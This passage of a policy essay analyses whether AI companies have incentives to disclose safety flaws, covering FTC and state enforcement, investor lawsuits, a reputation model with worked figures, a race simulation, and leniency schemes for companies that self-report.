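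Breaking a settlement is more expensive. Google paid $22.5 million in 2012 because it was already under an FTC order when it made misleading statements about privacy, including a claim that it followed an advertising industry code. The fine equalled about four hours of Google's revenue. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking a 2012 order, so the penalty for a second offence can be large. But if seven years pass between the order and the fine, the race in which the company was tempted to lie may be over.

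State attorneys general have nearly the same powers, and many state laws allow fines for a first offence. Curi reported that a group of attorneys general sued OpenAI on the day the FTC sent its demands, for allegedly misleading users, including children, about its chatbot's safety.

Private parties can also sue. A rival can sue over false advertising that costs it sales. Investors can sue a listed company, which Anthropic has been since November, over half-truths that inflated its share price. But in 2024 the Supreme Court held that investors can't sue over pure silence under the part of the main securities fraud rule that covers misleading statements. A company therefore faces less risk of investor lawsuits if it says nothing about its filter than if it praises the filter.

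### When does reputation keep a party honest?

Where the law offers so little, a party may worry more about losing the others' trust. Suppose withholding brings a single gain of *g*. The others find out with probability *q*, and the party then loses *v* in every later period because they share less with it. The party values a loss in the next period at a fraction *d* of the same loss today, a loss in the period after that at *d*², and so on. If the others find out, its total loss is

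*d·v* + *d*²*·v* + *d*³*·v* + … = *d·v*/(1 − *d*)

They find out only with probability *q*, so honesty pays if

*g* < *q·d·v*/(1 − *d*)

*d* depends on both a party's patience and how likely the relationship is to continue. If each period is a month, a party with *d* = 0.9 gives all future losses the weight of nine months of losses, while a party with *d* = 0.5 gives them the weight of one month. The table shows the largest gain that reputation can outweigh when *v* = 1.

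| Chance that the others find out (*q*) | Party expects a long race (*d* = 0.9) | Party expects the race to end soon (*d* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 7.2 | 0.8 |

For the impatient party, which thinks the end is near, a fourfold increase in the chance of discovery raises the limit only to 0.8, less than half the patient party's limit of 1.8 under poor detection. The limit also falls if the others take three more months to discover the withholding. At *q* = 0.2, it drops from 1.8 to about 1.3 for the patient party and from 0.2 to 0.025 for the impatient one.

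An immediate penalty can replace some of the lost restraint. With *d* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.2, it would take a fine of 8 on discovery, equal to eight months of reputational damage, to bring the limit back to 1.8, because 0.2 × (8 + 1) = 1.8. The formula assumes that *v* is constant, but *v* might rise late in the race, when models are more dangerous and a company would suffer most from missing a warning.

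*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) found a similar pattern in a simulated race where developers chose between safe and unsafe work. In its main example, unsafe developers worked one and a half times as fast as safe ones. The winner of the race got 10,000 points, and the fastest developer in each round got 4. An unsafe developer risked an accident in which it would lose everything. It might also be exposed in any round and get nothing for that round.

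In a race of 100 rounds, unsafe developers came to dominate even with a 60 per cent risk of an accident and a 50 per cent chance each round of being exposed. An unsafe developer needs about 67 rounds to finish, so if it is exposed in half of them it loses at most about 130 points, which is small compared with the prize of 10,000. All the developers would have done better if everyone had worked safely. In a race of a million rounds, the prize was worth only 0.01 points a round, and unsafe work became rare when the chance of exposure was high enough.

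Some of the simulated developers started out safe and then copied their opponent's last move, much as a party might respond to withholding by withholding information itself. In the long race, these developers held out against unsafe ones better than developers that were always safe, provided that exposure was unlikely. But they could always see their opponent's last move, whereas a real party can't retaliate against withholding it doesn't know about.

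Finke expects reputation to be the main reason great powers keep an agreement, assuming that governments can't switch off one another's AI systems. Without that ability, "only minor material factors" would bind them. Finke adds that reputation is most valuable if countries with and without advanced AI still gain from trading with each other, which is uncertain. A government that expected to win within months and not to need trade afterwards would have a low *d* and a low *v*, so reputation would do little to restrain it at the time when its secrets were most dangerous.

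AI companies may also have little public trust to lose. Olson reported that few people trust the industry, and that critics saw the companies' support for a slowdown as a way to protect their lead. If the public already assumes that companies hide things, one more discovery does little further harm to a company's reputation. Rivals and governments that deal with a company every month can still treat it differently from other companies, so its reputation among them may restrain it more than its public image does.

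### Should a party that comes forward escape punishment?

A harsh penalty deters a party from doing wrong, but it also gives a party that has already done wrong a reason to hide it. Suppose a company discovers that it has broken a safety rule that carries a $100 million fine. If the regulator has a 20 per cent chance of finding out, staying silent costs the company $20 million on average, while confessing costs $100 million. The company would therefore stay silent, even if the regulator halved the fine for companies that confess.

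To make confessing cheaper than hiding the violation, the regulator would have to reduce the fine for a party that confesses by more than 80 per cent. Doubling the fine wouldn't change that figure, because it would double the expected cost of both choices. In general, the percentage reduction has to be greater than the chance that the violation stays hidden.

Even if a regulator is lenient toward companies that confess, it needs a heavy fine for those that don't. Suppose it waives the whole fine for a company that confesses, but the company will face $10 million in lawsuits whenever the violation becomes public. If a silent company has a 20 per cent chance of being caught, a $100 million fine makes the expected cost of silence 20 per cent of $110 million, or $22 million, so the company confesses. With a $30 million fine, the expected cost is only $8 million, so the company hides the violation.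 The best combination is therefore a severe penalty for parties that hide a violation and a very small one for parties that report it.

American cartel law offers leniency to cartel members that confess. In 1993 the Justice Department made this leniency more generous and more predictable, and applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. The economist Nathan Miller later found that discoveries of cartels jumped after the change and then fell below their old level, as one would expect if leniency first exposed cartels and then discouraged new ones. Part of the effect comes from a race between members, because only the first to confess gets full protection. A company hiding its own broken filter has no partner to race, but it may fear that an employee will report the filter first.

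The government's response to the AI incidents of 2026 sends companies a less encouraging signal. The FTC's first demands went to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had searched their own records and published what they found. Curi also reported that the administration was responding to what it called Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems, which Anthropic had itself disclosed. Another developer could reasonably conclude that it is safer not to search its records, even though an investigation isn't a punishment and the FTC plans to contact other AI organisations later.

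Leniency has its own costs. A company could profit from months of silence and confess just before an auditor arrived. Victims may also feel that the company has bought its way out with a press release. A regulator can limit both problems by offering leniency only if the company:

- reports within days of discovering the problem, and before an outsider finds it;
- warns the people and companies at risk as well as the regulator;
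- repairs the flaw and compensates anyone it has harmed;
- hasn't lied about the problem in the meantime.

Under these conditions, the company gets leniency for the flaw but not for covering it up. The regulator should also punish companies that avoid necessary tests, or they would still be better off not knowing about flaws.

Who receives the report also matters. In aviation, NASA collects reports of near misses while a different agency punishes pilots, which makes it easier for pilots to confess. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would have each country set up a secure way for researchers to report forbidden discoveries made by accident. But the national agency that receives these reports would also impose the penalties, and the draft includes no promise of leniency for those who report. A researcher who had stumbled on a faster way to train models might well say nothing.

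The parties to voluntary talks can offer leniency without waiting for a regulator. If the company with the broken filter admits the flaw before the next meeting, its rivals should drop the short testing period they proposed before they knew about the flaw, but keep the company in the sharing scheme. If they expelled it, the next company to find a flaw would have good reason to keep quiet.
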